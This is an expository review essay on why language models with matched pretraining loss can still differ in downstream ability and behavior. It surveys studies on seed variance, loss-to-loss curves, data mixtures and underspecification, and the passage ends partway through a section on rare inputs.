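# Why matching aggregate loss does not imply matching model behavior

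## What pretraining loss measures and when two models match on it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights to improve its predictions over a very large body of text. In post-training, they turn the resulting text predictor into something people can use, such as a chat assistant.

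Pretraining loss is the standard measure of how well the first phase of a model's training went. It is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the next token of held-out text, which comes from the same sources as the training data but was not used in training. Lower is better. Researchers use pretraining loss to choose between training methods, decide how much data a model of a given size needs, and forecast how larger models will do. Because the loss is an average over many tokens, two models can have the same loss and still behave differently, so a finding about one may not carry over to the other.

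### The parts of the loss

Let P be the true distribution of text, over sequences of n tokens, and let Q be the model. The loss is

$$L(Q) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log Q(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big].$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. If the model gave the token that came next a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the sum. A probability of one half adds 0.69 nats, and a probability of 1 in 100 adds 4.6.

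The probabilities of the single tokens multiply to the probability of the whole sequence, so the sum is just −log Q(w). Now split that quantity in two:

$$-\log Q(w) = -\log P(w) + \log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

Averaging over text drawn from P and dividing by n gives

$$L(Q) = h(P) + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The same identity, with the terms rearranged, appears in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). The term h(P) is the per-token entropy of the text, or how unpredictable the text is even to a reader who knows the true distribution. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the total extra loss from predicting with Q when the text comes from P. It is never negative and is zero only when Q and P agree. Divided by n, it is the excess loss per token, the only part of the loss that better training can remove.

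Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin "The coin came up", and half continue with "heads" and half with "tails". The entropy at that point is 0.693 nats. A model that gives "heads" 80% and "tails" 20% has an average loss there of 0.916 nats, so its excess loss is 0.223 nats. A model that gives "heads" 20% and "tails" 80% has exactly the same loss, even though it favors the other word.

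A loss curve does not show how much of the loss is entropy and how much is excess. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that the same is true of the loss on a single word, and that separating the two would take human readers. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimated the entropy roughly, using the lowest loss that any model in its comparison reached, about 0.71 bits per byte of text. This is strictly an upper bound, since no model's loss can go below the entropy. At about four bytes per English token, it is about 2 nats per token.

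The other route is extrapolation. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the usual scaling law,

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

to models of 14 to 600 million parameters, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For 600 million parameters and 30 billion tokens their fitted constants give a loss of about 2.48 nats. Of that, 0.67 comes from the limited size of the model, 0.46 from the limited data, and 1.35 is E, the part that remains however far both grow. E equals the entropy of the text only on the assumption that an unlimited model would learn the distribution perfectly. It is also poorly pinned down, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6, so even in a careful study the excess loss of a given model is uncertain by several tenths of a nat.

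On the same text, the entropy is the same for both models and cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. Equal loss therefore means equal excess loss, whatever the entropy is, though the two models may still differ from each other. If the loss is per token, the models must also split the text into tokens the same way, so researchers who compare across tokenizers convert to bits per byte. Some papers instead report perplexity, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines as the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in the text. It is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.48 nats is a perplexity of about 12, as if the model were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at every step.

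### Why researchers trust the number

Researchers compare models by loss partly because it is convenient to measure. It requires only held-out text and one pass of the model over it, with no questions to write or answers to grade. Each token provides a measurement, so a few million tokens give a steady average, whereas a benchmark may have only a thousand questions, each scored right or wrong.

Loss also falls smoothly with scale. Qin and colleagues fitted their scaling law, extended to cover repeated and paraphrased training data, only on models of 14 and 30 million parameters, then used it to predict the losses of models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 8% of the loss. That is good for planning a training run, but at a loss near 3 it is roughly a quarter of a nat, far more than the loss differences between models said to match.

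*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that accuracy on individual benchmark tasks varied considerably from one checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) to the next, especially in small models. Scoring the same tasks by the probability of the right answer gave smoother curves. Where those curves had a clear minimum, the best batch size according to them was nearly the same as the best according to held-out loss.

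Loss became a measure of ability, as well as of text prediction, because it tracks benchmark averages. Qin and colleagues plotted their models' mean accuracy on five standard tests against held-out loss. Models of every size fell on a single curve, whether or not they had trained on repeated or paraphrased text. For harder tests such as grade-school mathematics, where models this small score near chance, they measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer and again got one curve. They conclude that loss is a "sufficient statistic" for downstream capability, meaning that once the loss is known, the training settings give no further information. That is a strong claim, given that they tested only averages over several benchmarks, in models of at most 600 million parameters, all trained on text from one corpus.

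Pretraining loss averages over all tokens in all documents, so it can also hide differences in loss between documents. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue for loss as a predictor of model abilities, but they note that the probability of a right answer depends on the loss on that answer given that question. They also found that pretraining loss is not uniform across documents.

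### How close counts as equal

Two training runs rarely end at exactly the same loss. Each starts from random weights and goes through its data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. If changing only the seed shifts the loss by some amount, a smaller gap between two models is not evidence that one predicts text better.

In the most direct measurement, from August 2026, Liu, Zheng and colleagues repeated the training of a 124-million-parameter model on web text, changing only one seed at a time (*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*). Averaged over all training steps after the warm-up and over all pairs of runs, the absolute difference in smoothed training loss was 0.0111 nats when only the initial weights differed and 0.0162 when only the data order did. These figures do not measure gaps in final held-out loss. The data-order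 figure may be somewhat inflated, because the two runs' losses are measured on different text at each step.

Final held-out loss varies between seeds by a similar amount. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, five times for each kind of seed change. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when they varied the initial weights, 0.0072 when they varied the data order and 0.0082 when they varied both. Five runs each are too few to distinguish these figures, but changing either seed alone seems to produce nearly all of the spread. If the losses are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.008 means that two runs differ by about 0.009 on average, close to the lower of the August figures.

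For models of this size, two models count as equal, or loss-matched, if their losses on the same text differ by no more than about 0.01 to 0.02 nats. This gap is small by the field's standards but not negligible. Liu and colleagues observe that studies of new optimizers (the algorithms that update the weights) routinely treat differences of around 0.01 as meaningful, though they call this a practical convention, not a universal threshold. In the fitted example above, 0.01 nats is about 1% of the excess loss. An average gap of that size could come from one model being a full nat worse on one token in a hundred and no worse on the rest.

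The tolerance assumes that training goes smoothly. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained 111-million-parameter models with five seeds per setting and found very little variation, except when the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) was held constant at the highest value tested. In that setting, the loss sometimes spiked and the run did not fully recover. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new runs, with nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Most behaved very similarly, but a few were outliers. At 1.3 billion parameters, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that perplexity was relatively stable across eight seeds while accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly. These models are all small by current standards. Measuring the variation at the frontier would require repeating an entire pretraining run several times,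 so the tolerance there is an extrapolation.

Runs can also match much more closely than runs with different seeds do, even when their weights develop quite differently. Liu and colleagues kept both seeds fixed and changed the learning rate and the size of the weights together, so that the ratio between the two, which they call the effective learning rate, followed the same course in every run. The loss curves then stayed within 0.0018 to 0.0026 nats of a reference run on average. They caution that matched loss curves need not imply matched parameters, representations (the internal activations that encode a model's input) or downstream performance.

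### What happens after pretraining, and two kinds of behavior

Pretraining loss describes the base model, the network before post-training changes its weights further. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Preference optimization may then push the model toward answers that people or other models rated higher, and reinforcement learning may reward it for outcomes such as a correct solution or a program that passes its tests. The second International AI Safety Report, as excerpted in a blog post titled *AI Safety* (2026), finds that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Comparing pretraining losses leaves out the effects of these techniques, and two base models with equal loss may also respond differently to them.

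Loss may bear differently on two kinds of behavior, capabilities and propensities. A capability is what a model can do when it tries, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it could act otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that can find the best assignment of staff to tasks but often doesn't because it favors one gender. In the paper's model, the chance of success rises steadily with capability, but it peaks at an intermediate level of a propensity such as risk aversion, because both too little and too much can cause failure. In the paper's experiments, the two measures together predicted performance better than either did alone.

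For safety, a model's propensities are often more worrying than its capabilities. *PropensityBench* (2025), which gave models access to dangerous tools and pressured them to use those tools, reports that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. That result concerns capability and not loss, but it means that a metric that tracks capability well could still be a poor predictor of what a model will choose to do.

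Physicists speak of universality when systems made of very different parts, such as a fluid near its critical point and a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, share the same scaling exponents. Similarly, language model training runs that differ in their details might share the exponents that describe how loss falls with scale, while their other properties can vary.

There are three views of what equal loss implies. The first is that loss is enough to predict performance once the training data are fixed. Du and colleagues argue this from more than 30 models whose scores on 12 tasks followed their loss regardless of model size. The second is that many different models can have the same loss. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a model whose loss was 0.012 nats worse after pretraining, about the difference that changing the seed makes, did noticeably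 better after fine-tuning. The third is that universal laws determine some properties of a model but not others, so what equal loss implies depends on the property.

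## The view that loss predicts ability once the training data are fixed

Researchers often want to compare ways of building a language model by loss alone, and some hold that this is safe if the models are trained on the same data. On this view, two base models with equal loss will do equally well on downstream tasks, whatever their size, architecture or training schedule.

The case for the view starts from the fact that loss measures the result of training, whereas model size and compute measure what went into it. Size and compute are poor measures of what a model has learned. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, because it trained on more and better-filtered text. The same amount of compute also produces different losses depending on how developers divide it between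 parameters and tokens.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that loss "fully captures capability" as long as the data stay fixed, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. If they are right, a design that reaches every loss more cheaply than another also reaches every ability more cheaply, including abilities nobody expected. Researchers could then choose between designs without being able to forecast any particular ability. They could also save a great deal of money by comparing designs in small models, because Lourie and colleagues found regular scaling laws in carefully tuned models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one graphics processor.

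### One curve for models of every size

Du and colleagues made the first broad test of the idea. They trained three models from scratch, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. All three models used the same corpus (four parts English to one part Chinese), tokenizer and architecture. The researchers tested every checkpoint on 12 tasks, six in English and six in Chinese, using prompts without fine-tuning.

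For each task, they plotted score against training loss, and the points from the three models fell on one curve. When they plotted score against compute, the models fell on different curves for most tasks. The contrast matters because loss and scores both improve during training, so the two would correlate anyway.

The table gives two correlations between loss and score for each task. The first (Spearman) measures how consistently a lower loss goes with a higher score, and the second (Pearson) measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For both, −1 means perfect agreement.

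| Kind of task | English version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia from memory | −0.996 / −0.994 | −0.984 / −0.982 |
| Commonsense continuation | −0.996 / −0.994 | −0.986 / −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | −0.977 / −0.963 | −0.988 / −0.993 |
| Finding what a pronoun refers to | −0.978 / −0.988 | −0.947 / −0.972 |
| Exam questions | −0.804 / −0.903 | −0.831 / −0.884 |
| Grade-school math problems | −0.975 / −0.874 | −0.948 / −0.829 |

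These correlations are high, but a high correlation over a long training run is weaker evidence than equal scores at equal loss. A Pearson correlation of −0.994 leaves a typical error of about 11% of the standard deviation of the scores. If the trivia scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, a typical score would be about 1.6 points off the fitted line. Some of that error may arise because the relationship isn't quite linear, but competing models often differ by 1.6 points.

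A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a model that finishes training at that point, because developers lower the learning rate toward the end. So Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models to completion, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The final scores again largely fell on common curves, though all 28 models stayed near chance on exam questions and math.

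Du and colleagues also looked at two families of open models. For LLaMA, they read losses and scores off the figures in its original paper, for models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on six tasks. Most points followed one trend, except that the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss during the first 10% of its training tokens, while its loss was above 1.8. They suspect that smoothing in the published curves distorted this part, but they had no checkpoints to test that explanation. For Pythia, models of different sizes fell on one curve on each of six tasks. Each family had its own corpus, so these results show a shared curve within each family, not across families.

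### A loss threshold for new abilities

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers call such abilities emergent and usually define them by model size. Du and colleagues instead call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

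Four of their tasks fit this definition, namely the exam questions and the math problems in both languages. Until the training loss fell to about 2.2, models of all three sizes scored at chance, which is 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. Below that, scores rose as the loss fell. The threshold was about the same for all four tasks, even though they differ in language and format.

The new definition also explains why others saw a threshold in size. If the number of training tokens is fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters N as

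$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where L∞ is the loss of an infinitely large model and N₀ and α are fitted constants. A model has the ability once L(N) drops below the threshold η, which happens when N is larger than N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). A researcher who varies only model size will therefore see the ability appear at a certain size. With more training tokens, it should appear in a smaller model.

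Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that the sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that measures with partial credit improve smoothly. In response, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions using the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. The jump remained under both measures. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75, which is what a model scores by giving each of the four options 25% every time. A model that always picks the first option with full confidence scores 1.5, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without any knowledge of the subject.

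How sharp the threshold looks may depend partly on chance. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on synthetic tasks and also continued training two small language models with 80 different seeds. Near the size at which an ability appears, the runs split into those that acquired it and those that did not. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size, but a plot with one run per size could show either a sudden jump or a gentle slope. Du and colleagues had only one run of each of their three large models, so they could not have seen this split.

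The loss value of 2.2 also applies only to their corpus and tokenizer. Berti and colleagues add that the evidence is correlational, and nobody has explained why these abilities appear at that loss.

### From the loss on one text to the loss on another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, gave such curves a formula. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets that ranged from web pages to pure code. A model's loss on one text, x, predicted its loss on another, y, through a shifted power law:

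$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y.$$

L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on texts x and y. Text x is usually held-out pretraining text. Text y can be another corpus or the correct answers to a benchmark. For a benchmark, L_y is the loss on the correct answer given the question.

E_x is the lowest loss on x that a model could reach with unlimited parameters and unlimited tokens from its training data, and E_y is the same limit for y. Both limits depend on the training data and the test text. A model trained only on English prose will have a high limit on code. The difference L_x − E_x is the part of the loss on x that more parameters and more of the same data could still remove.

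K sets how much loss on y corresponds to that remaining part, and κ sets the shape of the curve. If κ is 1, the relation is a straight line. If κ is below 1, equal improvements on x bring larger improvements on y as L_x nears its limit. If κ is above 1, they bring smaller ones.

κ was mostly close to 1 between corpora. The clearest exceptions were models trained on text with little or no code and then evaluated on code, where returns diminished. κ was usually below 1 for benchmark questions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that these questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which only larger models fit, or which models fit only late in training.

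Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same kind of relation between the losses of two models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from different datasets. This let them train eight small models on a new dataset and predict the loss of a much larger one. For a model with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the compute of any model in the fit, their two methods' predictions of the loss were off by 1.2% and 1.6% on HellaSwag (a test of commonsense continuation) and by 10% and 18% on ARC-Easy (a set of grade-school science questions). The limits E_x and E_y are hard to estimate from small models, and the researchers think poor estimates of them explain many of the errors.

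They saw no thresholds, and the loss on correct answers fell smoothly as pretraining loss fell. This need not contradict the threshold at 2.2, because a model picks the right option only when that option is more probable than the others, and as Du and colleagues note, the loss on wrong options can fall at the same time as the loss on the right one. In later experiments, a model's loss on the harder ARC-Challenge questions followed the power law closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

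### Changing one ingredient at a time

Those later experiments tested which ingredients of training determine the curve, which a study with one architecture and one training recipe could not show. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints. Their baseline was Llama, a transformer, trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They changed an ingredient, trained new models from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints lay on the baseline's curve or formed a separate one. They fitted each curve to 200 to 800 checkpoints from models of different sizes and seeds at different points in training.

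The curve moved a long way when the training data changed from FineWeb-Edu to C4, a general web crawl, or to a version of The Pile (a mixture of many sources) without its copyrighted text. In existing models from other developers, even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that replacing Llama with Mamba, which processes text through a running memory instead of the transformer's attention mechanism, barely changed the curve. A different tokenizer had a small effect once they measured loss per byte. Model size (59 to 420 million parameters), context length (1,024 to 3,076 tokens), learning rate, weight decay and learning rate schedule made almost no difference. They left out runs with Adam, an older optimizer, because most of those failed to converge. One group of existing models departed from the curves, and the researchers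 suspect this is because those models use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them.

They measured the area between the curves over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte. Changing the data gave an area of 0.22, which is an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte. Changing the architecture, optimizer settings, size or context length gave an area of 0.02 each, which is an average gap of 0.01. Changing the tokenizer gave an area of 0.01.

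They conclude that two models that train on the same data and reach similar loss will have closely matched test performance, even if their training setups differ. In one of their pairwise comparisons, a Mamba model and a Llama model of about 420 million parameters both reached a loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu after training on it. On correct answers, Mamba and Llama had losses of 3.01 and 3.02 on HellaSwag, 2.14 and 2.24 on MMLU, and 5.27 and 5.73 on ARC-Easy. The ARC-Easy gap of 0.46 nats means that Mamba gave the average answer token about 1.6 times the probability that Llama did, so the two models were closely matched on HellaSwag but not on ARC-Easy. In pairs of the same size trained on C4 or The Pile, the ARC-Easy gap was only about 0.1, so the larger gap may be partly noise.

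In the same data, a small difference in pretraining loss can accompany a large difference in MMLU loss. Two Mamba models of different sizes, both trained on FineWeb-Edu, had losses of 2.98 and 2.90 on that text and 3.26 and 2.14 on MMLU. Between these two models, each 0.01 nats of pretraining loss went with about 0.14 nats on MMLU. Two models whose pretraining losses differ by no more than ordinary seed-to-seed variation could therefore differ noticeably on MMLU even if both lay exactly on the curve.

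### Why a change of data moves the curve

The training data determine which kinds of text a model predicts well. Two data recipes can therefore produce models with the same aggregate loss on an evaluation set, even though one model predicts news stories better and the other predicts textbooks better. Scores on a test of science questions depend much more on how well a model predicts textbooks.

Small changes in the training mixture can have large effects. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed a small amount of fact-dense text (synthetic biographies) into a large web corpus. The models learned the facts only when the biographies exceeded a certain share of the corpus. Below that share, they learned essentially none, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The proposed explanation is that a model of limited size stores whatever lowers its total loss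 most, and storing rare biographies lowers it very little. Two mixtures on either side of that share could therefore produce models with nearly the same loss on web text but very different scores on questions about the biographies.

The power law makes the effect of a recipe easy to calculate. Suppose two developers measure their models on the same held-out web text, x, and on the correct answers to a science quiz, y. Recipe A contains many textbooks and recipe B contains few. In this invented example K is 2 and κ is 0.8 for both recipes, so only the limits differ. For recipe A, E_x is 2.0 and E_y is 1.0. For recipe B, E_x is 2.1 and E_y is 1.6. Both models reach a loss of 2.5 on the web text. Then

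$$L_y^{A} = 2\,(2.5-2.0)^{0.8} + 1.0 \approx 2.15, \qquad L_y^{B} = 2\,(2.5-2.1)^{0.8} + 1.6 \approx 2.56.$$

Their losses on the web text are equal, but model A gives the tokens of a correct quiz answer about 1.5 times the probability that model B does. Further training does not remove the gap. When both models reach a loss of 2.2 on the web text, model A's quiz loss is 1.55 and model B's is 1.92. Model B's quiz loss cannot go below 1.6, a level that model A passes when its web loss is about 2.22. The loss on web text predicts the quiz result exactly only if the recipe is known.

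Mayilvahanan and colleagues observed something close to this in two Mamba models with 421 million parameters. One was trained on The Pile without its copyrighted text and the other on C4. They had nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, which neither had trained on. The table gives their losses on FineWeb-Edu and on the correct answers to five tests.

| Text or test | Trained on The Pile | Trained on C4 |
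|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (held-out text) | 3.32 | 3.31 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense continuation) | 3.23 | 2.94 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 4.14 | 3.73 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 5.58 | 5.69 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 6.07 | 6.34 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.51 | 5.04 |
| Average of the five tests | 4.70 | 4.75 |

The model trained on C4 was better at everyday situations and the model trained on The Pile was better at exams and science, but their averages differ by only 0.05. A researcher who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that equal loss means equal ability even for models trained with different recipes.

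### Extensions and failures since then

Qin and colleagues found that repeating or paraphrasing text from one corpus kept their models on a single curve relating loss to ability. It is harder to predict how much two corpora can differ before the curve changes.

Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer architectures, one that places normalization layers, which rescale the activations, before the main computation in each block and one that places them after it. Across hundreds of settings and models of up to 134 million parameters, both designs followed the same trend of accuracy against loss on several tasks easy enough for such small models. The test is narrow, and elsewhere in the paper they assume that loss predicts accuracy instead of testing it. They also say that changing the data breaks this relationship, so their method cannot help researchers who want to improve the data.

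The view also depends on the loss on correct answers tracking the score. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports a nearly linear relation between a model's loss on a benchmark and its performance there, within the range of models it covers. Outside ordinary text, the results are mixed. For models of particle physics data, *Predict before you train* (2026) found that lower pretraining loss went with better results on two benchmarks after fine-tuning, but it warns that this is not evidence that loss alone predicts performance on arbitrary new physics questions. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that loss fell steadily as models and data grew, but that, depending on the task, loss alone did not predict downstream results in some settings.

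Forecasters may not need to predict loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, and reports that this is simpler and more accurate than two-stage methods. This is consistent with the view, because in a fixed setup the budget also determines the loss.

The most direct challenge comes from Elhady and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They continued pretraining Llama 2, a mostly English model with 7 billion parameters, to teach it Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version was trained only on the new language, and the other on a mixture with 20% English. The two reached almost the same perplexity in the new language, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven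 points, according to Berti and colleagues. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the version without English never improved in the same way.

The cause seems to be in the first steps of training. Without English, the model quickly lost nearly all of its ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, an ability the tests require, and its weights moved much further from where they started.

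Defenders of the view can reply that the two versions had different training data, so the condition of fixed data did not hold. The loss was also measured only on the new language, while one version had trained on English too. But Elhady and colleagues also recovered the missing ability without adding any English, by training with a running average of the weights, which limits how far the weights move. This changed the training method but not the data, so the difference in data cannot be the whole explanation.

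### What the tests covered

Nearly all of this evidence concerns base models that answer from prompts. The largest models trained for these tests had 32 billion parameters, and the figures for LLaMA-65B came from published plots. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. Du and colleagues note that instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, can raise scores on MMLU and on math problems. They also cite earlier work in which models with the same pretraining loss performed differently after fine-tuning, and they limit their own claim to models that have not been fine-tuned.

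These experiments measured either scores over a whole benchmark or average losses on correct answers, and none measured propensities. Two models can each answer 60% of the questions correctly but get different questions right. The loss on the correct answer also doesn't show which wrong answer a model prefers, or what it does when a question has no correct answer, such as a request it should refuse. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say it remains an open question whether models on the same curve have similar internal representations or behavior.

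The tests also used only conventional training methods. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite work by Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who trained a small model first and then added layers in stages. This changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy on downstream tasks.

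## The view that one loss fits many different models

The studies that found one curve for models of every size compared only averages, which can hide differences between models. Some researchers focus on those differences. They think that a great many models share any given loss, and that factors largely unrelated to loss determine which one a training run produces.

To see why there are so many, split the excess loss by context, meaning all the text that comes before the token to be predicted. Let w(c) be the share of tokens in the text that follow context c. Then

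$$\text{excess loss}(Q) = \sum_{c} w(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

Two models have equal loss on the same text when their sums are equal. This is only one equation, while a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 49,999 probabilities to set in every context, so almost all of them remain free to vary. The exception is an excess loss of zero. Because no term in the sum can be negative, every term must then be zero, and the model must match the true distribution in every context that occurs in the text. At any higher loss, a model can be worse than another in one context and better in a different one, and still have the same total loss.

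A network with a limited number of weights can't set each probability separately, so this counting shows only that equal loss allows differences. Applying the argument to real models requires two more empirical claims. The models with a given loss must differ in ways that people care about, and ordinary training runs must actually produce different ones.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known evidence that many models can reach the same loss and still behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Statisticians already used the term Rashomon set for all the models whose loss falls below some threshold. D'Amour and colleagues studied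 which models from that set ordinary training procedures return, and how those models behave on other data.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5%. In the paper's simulations, the pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

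They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the wrong behavior does well on the training data. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. Any model that does well on such data will use the ink, so retraining on it won't help. If the training procedure is underspecified, however, retraining with a new seed can give a model with different flaws. So one way to test for underspecification is to retrain the same model several times, check that the copies do equally well on ordinary held-out data, and then compare them on unusual data.

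D'Amour and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They trained 50 copies on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing only the seed. The table gives the copies' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
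|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Accuracy varied more than twenty times as much across the 50 copies on pixelated images as on undistorted ones. If the accuracies are normally distributed, the best and worst copies would be about 11 percentage points apart on pixelated images. Accuracy on undistorted images did not predict which copies would do well on the distorted ones. The spread on ObjectNet was much smaller, so how much the seed matters depends on the test.

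Two copies also disagreed on the labels of 16% of the undistorted ImageNet images, although their accuracies were almost identical, and of 51% of the ObjectNet images. Many of the ObjectNet disagreements are probably between two wrong answers, since accuracy there was only 26%.

The same team also pretrained BERT, a 340-million-parameter language model that learns to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one, five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 between their judgments and people's.

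To check for gender stereotypes, D'Amour and colleagues tested whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many professions and compared the results with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, and it had little to do with how well a model did the task. In a similar experiment on working out whom a pronoun refers to, models from the same pretraining run tended to lean the same way, so part of the difference already existed before fine-tuning. The models were matched by task score, not by pretraining loss, but the five pretraining runs used the same data and recipe, so their losses should differ only by ordinary run-to-run variation.

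### Errors that average out

Models with the same loss can behave differently for several reasons, and the simplest is that the loss is an average. Suppose a text has two equally common contexts, A and B, and the next token in both is "heads" or "tails" with equal probability. One model gives "heads" a probability of 0.5 in context A and 0.9 in context B. Another gives it 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B. Each model is perfect in one context and has an excess loss of 0.511 nats in the other, so both have an average excess loss of 0.255 nats even though their predictions differ in both contexts.

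Differences in rare contexts are even easier to miss. If a model's loss is d nats higher on a fraction f of tokens, its average loss rises by f × d. For example, a model that loses an extra 5 nats on one token in a million gives the right token about 150 times less probability than it should in those cases, but its average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats. That is 2,000 times smaller than the 0.01 nats by which training runs with different seeds commonly differ.

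Du and colleagues trained their largest models on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. A millionth of that is about as long as twenty novels, and a model could get all of it badly wrong with no visible effect on its loss. To raise the loss by 0.01 nats, errors of about 5 nats per token would have to affect one token in 500. That is 5 to 6 billion tokens of the corpus, more than enough to cover a whole specialized subject.

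### Inputs that the text rarely or never contains

If a context never occurs in the text, its weight w(c) is zero, and the model's predictions there have no effect on its loss. Held-out loss doesn't measure these predictions either, because the held-out text lacks the same contexts. People do use models on such inputs, including logs of a software agent's last 300 commands and strings of odd characters that an attacker found by trial and error.

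A model's response to an input it was not trained on depends on how it generalizes from its training text, and several ways of generalizing can fit that text equally well. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of birds in nature and cars in cities. The classifier can learn to recognize either the bird or the trees behind it. Both methods give the right label on nearly every training photograph, but they give different labels to a photograph of a bird in a street.

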